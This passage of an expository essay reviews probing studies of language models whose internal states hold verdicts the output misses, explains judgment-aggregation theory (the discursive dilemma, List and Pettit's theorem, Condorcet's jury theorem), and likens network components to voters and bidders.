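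Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. The average margin dropped from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 82%. The margin's AUROC rose only from 0.88 to 0.89, so the examples seem to have mainly corrected the balance between YES and NO and taught the model little about logic. Letting the model write out its reasoning raised accuracy to 90%, which no threshold on the original margins could achieve, so the written reasoning probably adds computation.

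The bias depends heavily on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order. Accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), while the quality of the ranking changed much less. Laubrock altered prompts to bias the response. The threshold moved in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, but the model's ability to tell the two kinds of text apart changed in only three. The bias can also be towards No. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models decide to act, 18 of 21 models said Yes less often than they should have.

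The all-YES habit seems to start before training with human ratings, which rewards agreeable answers. The pretrained-only version of Qwen3-0.6B already had an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero. The corresponding 4-billion-parameter version was almost balanced. In this family, the bias looks like a weakness of small models that pretraining at a larger scale removes.

### Mazes and larger models

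Villuri and colleagues also tested a task where the model might have no hidden verdict, because a method that always found one would be worthless. Each prompt described an ant's moves on a grid ("move 3 units left; move 2 units up") and proposed a final position. Every false position was the true endpoint of some other path, so the position alone gave no clue to whether it was correct, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.50.

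Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58. The model apparently couldn't follow such paths without writing anything down, and the method correctly found almost no verdict. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.59 and the probe's was 0.70. That gap of about 0.12 is larger than the 0.08 on the logic questions, so the readout may lose relatively more when the model has only partly solved the problem.

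On the logic questions, the probe's advantage over the margin almost vanished in larger models, falling from 0.076 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. The remaining advantage still had some practical value, since the probe gave the correct verdict on 63% of the 82 questions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

The largest model had a different problem, which was that it sometimes left its verdict out of the text. When it had to choose between YES and NO, it was right 94% of the time, and its margin was on the correct side of the threshold in most cases. When it could write freely, its accuracy was 85%, lower than that of the 4-billion-parameter model, and 113 of its 1,200 responses used neither word.

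### When the readout misses the feature

The clearest examples of a readout that misses information come from models that listen to speech. In *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) asked five of these models whether speakers in two collections of recordings sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. On average, the models answered correctly 47% of the time, while a probe on the same internal states was right 75% of the time.

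Peng and Nuchged divided this gap by fitting the best simple rule they could to the four answers' logits. Any accuracy the rule gained over the model's own choice must come from information already in the logits, and any further gain by the probe suggests information missing from the logits. Both kinds of loss appeared in all ten combinations of model and collection, but in very different proportions. On one collection, Qwen2-Audio scored 70%, the rule 90% and the probe 96%, so most of the loss was in how the model used its logits. Phi-4-MM scored 28%, the rule 35% and the probe 72%, so adjusting its logits could not have recovered most of the difference.

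They then tested whether the information outside the readout affected the answer. They took two recordings of the same person speaking the same words with different emotions, and copied part of the model's state from one run into the other. Copying four directions that carried emotion but lay outside the readout changed the answer at most 2.1 percentage points more often than copying random directions did. For directions aligned with the readout, the difference was between 1.8 and 36.3 points. Most of these cases therefore come close to variant (a), with experimental evidence that the probe results lacked. In Qwen2-Audio, however, copying the outside directions at a middle layer did push the logits towards the other emotion, though usually too little to change the answer. This is variant (b), and the same information can apparently affect the output at one depth but have almost no effect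 at another.

### Separate directions for knowing and choosing

Multiple-choice questions show a similar gap in text models. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two probes on the same states, one to predict the correct option and the other to predict the option the model would choose. Each probe's weights define a few directions in the model's state, which Park and colleagues call the knowledge subspace and the prediction subspace. In the middle layers, the two subspaces were 60 to 80 degrees apart on average. In the later layers, they were almost at right angles, about as far apart as randomly chosen subspaces.

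The gap between the knowledge probe's accuracy and the model's depended on the kind of question. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Llama 3.1 8B chose the correct option 57% of the time and the probe 76%. On a test of age stereotypes, the figures were 60% and 89%. But on school and university science questions, which most directly test what a model has learned, the probe gained at most 0.2 percentage points.

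Park and colleagues also built a fix called KAPPA. At each chosen layer, it makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe. With KAPPA, Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 57% to 74%, which shows that the later layers can use the knowledge probe's signal once it lies in the directions the prediction probe reads.

It is less certain that the signal was knowledge, because the knowledge probe was trained on labelled questions from the same test. About half of the stereotype questions have "undetermined" as the correct answer. Llama chose it 13% to 27% of the time, and the probe chose it 38% to 51% of the time. The probe could have learned from the labels that this option is often right, which is a fact about the test, not something the model knew. Probes trained on one test also transferred poorly to most others. Park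 and colleagues compared KAPPA with two more elaborate methods but not with a simple correction for the model's preferred options, so their results don't show how much of the gap a better threshold would have closed. The choice between variants (a) and (b) therefore remains open.

### Answers that can be decoded but are not produced

When a question lists no options, the correct answer competes with many more alternatives. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) asked eight models short factual questions and examined the point where each model chose the first token of its answer. They counted the correct token as readable if, somewhere in the middle layers, it scored higher than up to eight decoys taken from the answers to other questions of the same type.

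A trained probe could read the correct token in 27% to 31% of the questions a model got wrong, compared with only 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. Two other methods gave similar or somewhat higher rates, but all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of the errors. The decoys also might not include the wrong answer the model gave. So a readable correct answer is weaker than the test case, which requires a feature that marks the asserted statement as false.

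Ruscio and Thompson next raised the correct token's support in the final state to the level typical of the model's correct answers. The correct token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of the errors, compared with fewer than 1% after a random change of the same size. This is weak evidence about what the model knew, because the researchers had to supply the correct answer to make the edit, and errors with a readable answer were no easier to repair than other errors. Even after the edit, the full answer was correct only 31% to 38% of the time. Several names can begin with the same token, and the model still has to produce the rest of the name.

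No one-number repair worked here. Removing the direction associated with common words corrected only 2% to 5% of the errors, even though the models leaned towards common words and their average state already favoured the wrong token in 67% to 82% of the errors. The failed runs lacked support for the particular fact. When a model answered a question correctly in one format and wrongly in another, copying the state from the successful run into the later layers of the failed one fixed 56% to 89% of the failures. Copying a state from a different question fixed at most 12%.

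These cases mostly look like variant (b). When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction that made a correct answer readable, its margin against the wrong answer fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1. So the feature was helping the correct answer, though not enough. They treat this result as provisional until they have checked how they matched some of the records. Such measurements are easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of their paper, they mistakenly rescaled the final state twice and reported that Qwen2.5-3B barely responded to added support. In the corrected experiment, which also used different prompts, the model's figure was 91%.

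Counting letters produces a failure closer to the all-YES model. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked models how many times a letter occurs in a word, using equal numbers of words where the answer was 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was near the 33% expected from guessing, and the pretrained Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" nearly every time. Yet probes at the end of the word recovered the count with more than 80% accuracy in most layers. Some of this information never reached the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, components in the last two layers then lowered the probability of the correct count and raised that of "1". The lost information resembles variant (a) and the lowered probability resembles variant (b), so a single wrong answer can involve both.

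### How much the visible text gives away

All these comparisons assume that the probe has access to information an outside reader doesn't. Villuri and colleagues found that this assumption can fail badly when models write conclusions instead of judging them. They trained probes to predict which of the written conclusions were correct, and also built a simple classifier from ten features of the visible answer, such as length and format. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier reached an AUROC of at least 0.95, against at most 0.84 for the probe. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot from the text alone.

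Poor labels made the probes look better than they were. Keyword matching marked 15.7% of answers as correct, while two stronger language models applying a strict standard marked only 5.5% as correct. The keyword labels partly depended on how the answer was written, so a probe could score well by detecting style.

This undermines any claim of hidden knowledge that rests only on a probe predicting which of a model's free answers are right. It doesn't show that the internal states are uninformative, and other results are mixed. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), internal states improved on prompt features by at most about three percentage points in predicting correctness, a difference within the noise. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested predictions made 48 tokens into a model's reasoning, before it had stated an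 answer. Internal states reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for simple surface features, but a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well as the internal states.

Probes have beaten text-based methods more clearly on another task. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict what a request requires, such as whether the model must look something up or change something in an outside system. When the wording was deliberately misleading, the probes classified 58% to 62% of requests correctly, compared with 36% to 39% for the text-based methods. On ordinary requests, the probes were right at least 92% of the time, while the models were right 54% to 69% of the time when asked to apply the same categories. The comparison with the models favours the probes, which were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were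 given four.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Their metric, K, depends only on how the answers are ranked, and adding the same amount to every margin doesn't change the ranking. The probe's advantage must come from something else, such as information that the readout misses or the labelled examples the probe was trained on.

One way to separate these two explanations is to train a second classifier on the model's logits, using the same labelled examples as the probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B, a small model that had to remember which of six items went with which task. On the questions the fully trained model got wrong, the classifier that used the final state did not detectably outperform the one that used the logits. But with only about 20 training examples for each possible answer, the test could easily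 have missed a difference in the final state's favor.

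## How reliable members can form an unreliable group: judgment aggregation

A company can go wrong by ignoring its engineers, but a group can also reach an unsound position even when every member reasons correctly and every vote counts equally. The theory of judgment aggregation began with such a case, a puzzle about courts.

### The three judges

Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges vote as follows:

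| | Valid contract? (p) | Breach? (q) | Liable? (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

Each judge applies the law correctly to their own findings. But if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it finds that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, but also that the defendant isn't liable. This can happen because only Judge 1 belongs to both the majority that found a contract and the majority that found a breach.

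The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to such cases in 1986, though List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, traces a similar example to 1921. They worried that a court could reach opposite verdicts depending on whether its judges voted on the premises or on the conclusion. With a single judge, the two methods always agree. Mongin (2018), in *Judgment Aggregation*, thinks the lack of a clear solution casts doubt on the belief that courts with several judges are wiser than single judges.

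The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that any group that bases its decisions on reasons can face the same problem, which he called the discursive dilemma. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) give the example of three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these three claims. Each claim therefore passes two to one, but all three employees vote against giving up the pay rise.

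The problem can also build up over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers cutting other spending in September, its earlier votes limit what it can consistently decide, but a majority may well oppose the cuts.

Majority voting can produce this kind of inconsistency only when at least three propositions are connected. Any two majorities share at least one member, so if a group accepts two propositions, someone with consistent views accepts both. Three majorities, however, may have no member in common. In the contract case, majorities accept p, q and "not both p and q", but no judge accepts all three. In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi (2018) proves more generally that majority voting avoids such inconsistency exactly when the rules connecting the issues reduce to conditions on one or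 two issues at a time.

### List and Pettit's theorem

One might hope that some voting method other than majority rule would solve the problem. List and Pettit proved that no method can if it meets four conditions, which all sound reasonable:

- **Universal domain.** The aggregation rule must work for every possible combination of individual judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
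- **Anonymity.** The rule treats members alike. If two members swapped their judgments, the result would stay the same.
- **Systematicity.** The rule treats propositions alike. The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's judgments must be complete, meaning that for every proposition the group accepts either it or its negation. They must also be consistent and include whatever follows from them.

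By the theorem, no aggregation rule meets all four conditions for a group of two or more members whose questions include p, q, "p and q", and their negations.

The judges' votes are enough to prove this for a group of three. Judges 1 and 2 accept p, Judges 1 and 3 accept q, and Judges 2 and 3 accept "not both", so each proposition has two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of supporters matters, so the court must accept all three propositions or reject all three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself, because p and q can't both be true if "not both" is true. If it rejects them all, completeness requires it to accept "not p", "not q" and "p and q", which is also a contradiction.

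The proof extends to larger groups. For an odd number of members, we add people in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three propositions, so their support remains equal. For an even number, we choose votes so that half the members accept "p and q" and half reject it. The rule must then accept both the proposition and its negation, which is inconsistent, or accept neither, which is incomplete.

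The proof doesn't rely on majority voting, so it also rules out requiring two thirds of the votes, or even adopting the minority's view. List and Pettit concede that systematicity is the most controversial condition, and many ways of avoiding the result drop it.

### What happens without anonymity

A court could also stop treating its members alike, but this helps little. Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, proved that if the propositions are connected roughly as they are in the contract case, the only rules that meet the other three conditions are dictatorships and inverse dictatorships. In a dictatorship, the group always adopts the judgments of one particular member. In an inverse dictatorship, it always adopts the opposite of one particular member's judgments.

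An inverse dictatorship wouldn't work for the court, which leaves only dictatorship. If the chosen judge found a contract but no breach, the court would have to find a breach and liability but no contract.

The judges' votes help explain this result. When the judges split into two camps over a proposition, the court must side with one of them, and systematicity requires the same camp to win whatever the proposition is. If no judge could win alone against the other two, every pair of judges would win against the third. In the contract case, Judges 1 and 2 would then win on p, and Judges 1 and 3 would win on q. The court would have to find the defendant liable, but only Judge 1 supports this, so Judge 1 would win alone, which contradicts the assumption. Some judge can therefore win alone, and a slightly longer argument shows that this judge must win every time.

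Giving some members extra votes therefore can't solve the problem by itself. Weighted voting still treats all propositions alike, so it can guarantee consistency only if one member can outvote everyone else combined.

Dietrich and List also proved a theorem that replaces systematicity with a weaker condition called independence. The group's judgment on a proposition must still depend only on the votes on that proposition, but each proposition can have its own voting rule. If the group must also accept whatever its members unanimously accept, dictatorship is again the only possibility, provided that the propositions are more tightly connected. Rankings of three or more options are connected in this way, so the theorem includes as a special case (for rankings without ties) the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no reasonable voting system can always turn individual rankings into a coherent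 group ranking.

This second theorem does not apply to the contract case, because the questions there are not connected tightly enough. The court could therefore answer yes to a question only if all three judges do, and otherwise answer no. It would then find the defendant liable exactly when it finds both a contract and a breach, so its judgments would always be consistent and complete. But this rule is heavily biased towards no, since a single mistaken judge can block a correct finding.

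### Ways out and what they cost

The most popular solution is the premise-based procedure. The judges vote on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant breached it, and the law then determines the verdict, which here is that the defendant is liable. This guarantees consistency but ignores the votes on the conclusion. The employees in the other example would give up a pay rise that every one of them wanted to keep.

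The group also has to agree on which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit note that one person may infer "p and q" from separate judgments on p and q, while another finds "p and q" easier to judge and uses it to decide about p. Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, point out that the result can also depend on how far back in an argument the group votes. Suppose a university gives teachers credit if they either lecture well or supervise well. One committee member thinks a candidate lectures well but doesn't supervise well, another thinks the opposite, and a third thinks the candidate does neither well. The candidate fails on each skill by two votes to one, but passes by two votes to one if the committee votes on "lectures well or supervises well".

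Voting on premises also rewards insincere voting. Judge 3 believes that the defendant broke the terms of the alleged contract but that no valid contract existed. If Judge 3 strongly opposes a finding of liability, he or she can vote that there was no breach. The judges then decide two to one that there was no breach, and the defendant is not held liable. List reports that any aggregation rule immune to this sort of manipulation must satisfy independence, which the premise-based procedure does not satisfy.

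More generally, a group can rank its propositions by priority and take a majority vote on each in turn, unless its earlier judgments already settle it. Whoever sets the order can influence the result. For example, if the court voted first on whether there was a contract and then on liability, it would find a contract but no liability, and would have to conclude that there was no breach.

Under the conclusion-based procedure, the judges vote only on whether the defendant is liable. In the contract case, the verdict is "not liable". The court takes no position on the premises, so it avoids inconsistency but cannot give reasons for its verdict. Pettit considers this a serious drawback, because people affected by a decision should be able to challenge the reasoning behind it.

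Another option is to require a supermajority. In the contract case, any threshold above two thirds prevents inconsistency. Three majorities of that size always share at least one member, so the group can't accept p, q and "not both" unless some member does too. But such groups often fail to reach a decision. For three judges, a threshold above two thirds means unanimity, so the court in our example would reach no judgment on any of the three questions. A group may also accept two premises without drawing the conclusion. If seven of ten members accept p and seven accept q, as few as four may accept both.

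A group may not need a special procedure if its members' opinions are similar enough. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. List calls this unidimensional alignment. If the group has an odd number of members, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the majority's judgments match that person's and must be consistent. A political spectrum might produce this pattern. But the three judges can't be lined up this way, and a group can't count on its members' opinions fitting the pattern, although discussion may help.

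The group could also let one member decide. A milder version lets a chairperson resolve inconsistencies only when they arise, perhaps with a right of appeal. List and Pettit compare this to the authority of a company's directors, whom shareholders can overrule. The more often the chairperson steps in, the less the group's position reflects what the other members think.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* also discusses a compromise, in which the group adopts the consistent set of judgments that differs least in total from its members' judgments. In the contract case, this produces a three-way tie, so the court still needs a way to break ties. Each judge's own set of answers differs from the other two judges' answers in four places altogether, while answering no to everything differs from all three judges' answers in five.

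### Condorcet's jury theorem

A group's judgments can be consistent but false. In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet studied the separate question of whether a group is likely to be right.

Suppose an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each person has the same chance of being right, above 50% but below 100%, independently of the others. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote among three or more such people is more likely to be right than any one of them. As the group grows, the majority's chance of being right approaches 100%.

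For three people who are each right 70% of the time, the majority's chance of being right is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. The theorem also shows that if each person is right less than half the time, the majority does worse than a single person, and its chance of being right approaches zero as the group grows.

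If people differ in reliability and we know how reliable each one is, weighting their votes is better than counting them equally. When both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a person who is right with probability c is log(c/(1 − c)). Under this rule, one person who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are each right 60% of the time.

### Voting on the premises or the conclusion

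Suppose that there was in fact a contract and that the defendant breached it. Each of the three judges has a 70% chance of being right on each question, independently of the other question and the other judges.

If the judges vote on the premises, the court needs a correct majority on both. The chance of this is 0.784 × 0.784, or about 61%. If they vote on the conclusion, a judge will vote for liability only after getting both premises right, which has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. The chance that at least two judges do so is

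0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 0.485

or about 49%. This small shortfall below one half matters a great deal in a large court, because Condorcet's theorem now works in reverse.

| Number of judges | Correct verdict, voting on premises | Correct verdict, voting on conclusion | Inconsistent majorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 61.5% | 48.5% | 13.0% |
| 11 | 85.0% | 47.3% | 37.7% |
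| 101 | over 99.9% | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| 10,001 | about 100% | 2.3% | 97.7% |

As the number of judges increases, the chance of a correct verdict approaches 100% if they vote on the premises and 0% if they vote on the conclusion. The last column gives the chance that majorities accept both premises but reject the conclusion, as in the original puzzle. With 10,001 judges, this is almost certain, even though every judge is fairly reliable on both questions.

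List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, proved the general result behind this example. When both premises are true and each member's reliability on each premise is between 50% and √0.5 (about 70.7%), large groups almost always end up with inconsistent majorities. Above that threshold, they almost never do, and both procedures tend towards the correct verdict. The threshold rises with the number of premises, to about 87% for five and 93% for ten, so members need to be more reliable before a large group can safely vote on the conclusion alone.

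These results assume that both premises are true. If either is false, the defendant isn't liable, and a judge can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reasons. For example, a judge may wrongly think that there was no contract and fail to notice that there was no breach. Bovens and Rabinowicz took this possibility into account when they compared the two procedures, using the example of a university department that grants tenure only to candidates who are good enough at both teaching and research. *Democracy and Argument* is a short version of their fuller study, *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006).

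For three judges who are each right 70% of the time on each premise, their formulas give these chances of a correct verdict:

| True premises | Voting on premises | Voting on conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| both | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| exactly one | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| neither | 95.3% | 97.7% |

If each premise is as likely to be true as false, independently of the other, the two procedures are about equally likely to reach the right conclusion, at 80.7% for voting on the premises and 80.9% for voting on the conclusion. With eleven judges, voting on the premises is clearly better, at about 92% against 86%. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that voting on the conclusion is better mainly when the group is small, its members are not very reliable and the premises are rarely true.

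They also asked how often a group reaches the correct verdict for the right reasons, without a mistake about either premise. By this standard, voting on the premises is never worse than voting directly on the verdict. If most judges are right about both premises, the majority on each premise is also right, but the reverse doesn't hold. With three judges, voting on the premises succeeds 61.5% of the time and voting on the verdict 48.5%, whichever premises are true.

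Which standard is better depends partly on what knowledge is. If knowing something requires believing it for the right reasons, a group that wants knowledge should vote on the premises. But reliabilist philosophers think knowledge is true belief that comes from a reliable method. Bovens and Rabinowicz acknowledge that, on this view, voting on the conclusion is sometimes the better way for a group to gain knowledge.

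### How often majorities conflict in practice

The chance of inconsistent majorities also depends on how opinions are distributed. List considered a group whose members are equally likely to accept both premises, only the first, only the second, or neither. With three members, the chance of inconsistent majorities is about 9%, and it approaches 25% as the group grows. But if the chance of accepting both premises rises from 25% to 26% and the chance of accepting neither falls to 24%, the chance of inconsistency approaches 100% as the group grows, though it is still only 61% with 1,501 members.

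There is little evidence about real groups. List cites a study of three related environmental measures on the ballot in California in 1990. Voters passed two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the voters sampled had voted for that exact combination. The combination would presumably have failed in a separate vote. The winning positions on several issues can therefore form a combination that hardly anyone supports. This isn't quite the discursive dilemma, because no vote on the combination took place.

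### When the judges are not independent

The figures for large courts depend on two kinds of independence. The first is between a judge's answers to different questions. If each judge is instead either right about both premises or wrong about both, a judge has a 70% chance of reaching the correct conclusion, not 49%. Both procedures then give three judges a 78.4% chance of a correct verdict, and the majorities never conflict. Real judges probably fall between these two cases, since a careful judge is likely to do better on both questions.

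Condorcet's theorem requires the judges to be independent, which is hard to achieve. Dietrich and List point out in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that jurors usually see the same evidence, which can mislead them all. Suppose the evidence is misleading 20% of the time, and each juror is right 85% of the time when it is good but only 10% of the time when it is misleading, or 70% of the time overall. A majority of three is then right about 76% of the time, slightly less than the 78% for three independent jurors with the same overall accuracy. But adding more jurors can never raise the figure above 80%, because a large jury will almost always be wrong when the evidence is misleading.

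Applying the theorem separately to each body of evidence does not fully solve the problem. Once the evidence is fixed, the jurors' remaining errors may well be independent, but the theorem's other condition fails when the evidence is misleading, because each juror is then more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the two conditions are in fundamental tension, and that the supposed infallibility of huge groups results from unjustified assumptions. They still defend the more modest claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable than smaller ones.

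## Whether a neural network aggregates judgments as a group does

A court uses a rule to turn its members' judgments into a verdict. Similarly, a language model's readout combines the contributions of its components into an answer. Whether we can learn anything about the test case from the theory of judgment aggregation depends on how similar these two processes are.

### Components as voters

Like each logit, the margin between YES and NO is approximately a sum of the components' contributions:

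m = b + m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ

Here mᵢ is component i's direct contribution to the margin, and b is the starting state's contribution, which is the same for every question if every prompt ends with the same token.

A committee with weighted votes follows the same formula. If member i has weight wᵢ, then mᵢ is wᵢ when that member votes for a motion and −wᵢ when they vote against it. The term b is a fixed advantage for one side. The motion passes if the total is positive.

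In a committee, though, the ballots show how each member voted, and the rules separately set how much each vote counts. In a network, we can measure only the product of vote and weight. A component's contribution of −1 might be a strong "no" with little weight or a weak "no" with a lot of weight, and nothing in the network determines which.

The sum also leaves out the influence that a component has through later components. A closer comparison would be a committee whose members speak in turn and hear everyone who speaks before them.

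### An invented example with four components

Suppose a user tells a model that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks whether this is right. In this invented model there is no fixed bias, and only four components affect the margin. Three of them respond to the evidence about the claim, and each adds −1. The fourth adds +4 whenever the user states an opinion. The margin is

−1 − 1 − 1 + 4 = +1

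so the model says YES, although three of the four components count against the claim. With equal votes it would have said NO by three to one.

Unequal weights are appropriate when independent voters differ in reliability. If a voter is right with probability c, the best weight is log(c/(1 − c)), which is 1 for a voter who is right 73% of the time and 4 for one who is right 98% of the time. The model's sum would therefore be ideal if users' opinions about such matters were 98% reliable. If they were right only half the time, the fourth component should have no weight. Starting from even odds, the other three components would then give the claim about a 5% chance of being true. With the fourth included, the model's probability for YES is 73%.

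If the user had said something true, each of the three components would have contributed +1, and the margin would have been 7. This model agrees with every opinion, but its margins are still higher for true claims than for false ones, so this is another case of a misplaced threshold.

The count "three of the four components" depends on how we divide the network. If we treat the first three components as one, the vote is tied at one to one. If we split the fourth into four parts that add +1 each, the vote is four to three in favour of the claim. The margin is +1 in every case. A court has three judges however anyone describes it, but a researcher can divide a network into layers, attention heads, single neurons or directions that run through several layers. The parts of the theory that depend on counting members are therefore hard to apply to a network, while results about weighted sums apply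 more easily.

### The theorem's conditions

The example involves one heavy vote on one proposition, so it isn't a discursive dilemma, but a network could produce one. This would happen if three components contributed to three margins exactly as the three judges voted, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. The margins for "valid contract" and "breach" would both be +1, and the margin for "liable" would be −1. If the model were asked the three questions separately, its answers would contradict each other. List and Pettit's theorem would rule out a general way to prevent this only if networks had to meet all its conditions, and they don't have to.

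Anonymity requires the aggregation rule to treat members alike. Addition does this in one sense, because the total doesn't depend on which component supplied which number. But the numbers differ greatly in size, and training determines those sizes. Dropping anonymity doesn't help much on its own, because fixed weights still treat every proposition alike.

Networks avoid the theorem's conclusion mainly by violating systematicity, which requires the same votes to have the same effect on every proposition. How much an attention head takes from each earlier token depends on the prompt, so the same head might add 4 to one margin and nothing to another. Later components can also use the results of earlier ones. Suppose a feed-forward layer adds 3 to the margin for "liable" whenever the running state marks both the contract and the breach as established. That margin rises from −1 to 2, so the model's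 three answers are now consistent, and the network has in effect carried out the premise-based procedure. Feed-forward layers can respond to two conditions together without responding to either alone because they aren't linear.

In this repaired network, the model still outputs "liable" even though two of the three original components count against liability. One large contribution outweighs the smaller ones, as it did when the model agreed with the user's false claim about the Great Wall, but this time it makes the model's answers consistent with one another. A researcher who finds that a late component has overridden most of the others therefore can't tell whether this is a malfunction without knowing what that component responds to.

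The universal domain condition covers every combination of complete and consistent individual judgments, but few components of a network hold such judgments. A head that retrieves people's birthplaces may contribute nothing to a question about contracts. A component that favours the word NO lowers the margin for both a statement and its negation, whereas a judge who rejected both would be contradicting themselves. One training process also shapes all the components together, so many of the combinations the theorem allows may never occur, and a network needs to be consistent only on those that do.

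Collective rationality isn't guaranteed either. A model can contradict itself or leave a question open, as the largest model in Villuri and colleagues' experiment sometimes did. So the theorem doesn't imply that a network will be incoherent.

Two weaker conclusions still hold. A network can be inaccurate as a whole even if its parts are accurate, because the result also depends on how it combines them. And a whole that keeps its answers consistent may have to go against most of its parts on some question, as a court may when its judges vote on the premises instead of the verdict.

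### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

The readout adds up the components' logits, and the model then uses exponentials to convert the total into probabilities. Because the exponential of a sum is a product, the model's probability for a token is proportional to the product of the probabilities we would get by converting each component's logits separately. Computer scientists call this a product of experts.

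A toy model has a vocabulary of six tokens and receives the prompt "The quick brown". One attention head adds 1.5 to the logit for "fox", another adds 0.6 to the logit for "dog", and all the other logits are zero.

| | fox | dog | each of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 alone | 47.3% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Head 2 alone | 14.7% | 26.7% | 14.7% |
| Average of the two | 31.0% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
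| Sum of the logits | 43.5% | 17.7% | 9.7% |

The sum gives "fox" a higher probability than the average does. According to an argument from 2025, since revised, this kind of surplus is confidence that no component supplied, and it therefore limits how far anyone can control hallucination. Under the original version of the argument, even a correct prediction of "fox" was a lucky hallucination.

The average is the right benchmark if only one of the heads is trustworthy and we can't tell which. If the heads have independent evidence, confidence should often rise when they are combined. If two independent witnesses are each right 70% of the time, they are right 84% of the time when they agree, which is the figure that multiplying their probabilities gives. If both got their information from the same newspaper, confidence should stay at 70%, but multiplication still gives 84%. With ten such witnesses,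 it would give 99.98%. Adding logits can therefore make the model overconfident when components repeat one another's evidence. Training can correct for this by shrinking their contributions, because it adjusts all of them together to improve the model's final predictions.

In the revised argument, the surplus is the sum of the negative log probabilities that the components assign to the actual next token, minus the negative log probability that the whole model assigns to it. In the toy example the surplus is 1.84, whichever token comes next, and it is positive for any way of dividing a model into two or more components. Even two heads that contributed nothing would have a surplus of 1.79, so a positive result does not show a general flaw in transformers. Counting the two heads as one component makes the surplus exactly zero without changing any of the model's probabilities. The surplus therefore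 depends heavily on how the observer divides the network. This is acknowledged in the revised argument, which no longer uses a surplus as evidence that an answer is false or unsupported.

### Components as bidders

Another part of the same argument comes from the theory of auctions. It treats components as bidders who have private knowledge and try to influence the answer. Each one's payoff is the value it places on the answer minus a payment. The argument sets four requirements:

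- Reporting honestly is each component's best policy, whatever the others report.
- Every component with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge allows.
- The payments add up to zero, which is meant to express the idea that information can't come from nowhere.

The theorem is that no mechanism can meet all four conditions when the components compete over the same knowledge. In the simplest case, all the components share some relevant fact.

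Two components, A and B, are enough to show why. Suppose both hold a fact that adds 1 to the value of the answer, and the answer includes the fact if either of them reports it. By a theorem that the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont published in 1977, only one family of payment rules makes honesty the best policy while also selecting the best answer. Such a rule rewards each component according to how well the answer serves the others, and then charges it an amount that can depend only on what the others report. With two components, the rewards add up to the value of the answer, so the charges must add up to the same amount. Let a₁ be A's charge when B reports the fact and a₀ its charge when B doesn't, and define b₁ and b₀ for B in the same way. Then:

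- both report: a₁ + b₁ = 1
- only A reports: a₀ + b₁ = 1
- only B reports: a₁ + b₀ = 1
- neither reports: a₀ + b₀ = 0

Adding the first and last lines gives a total of 1 for the four charges, but adding the middle two gives 2, so no set of charges can satisfy all four lines.

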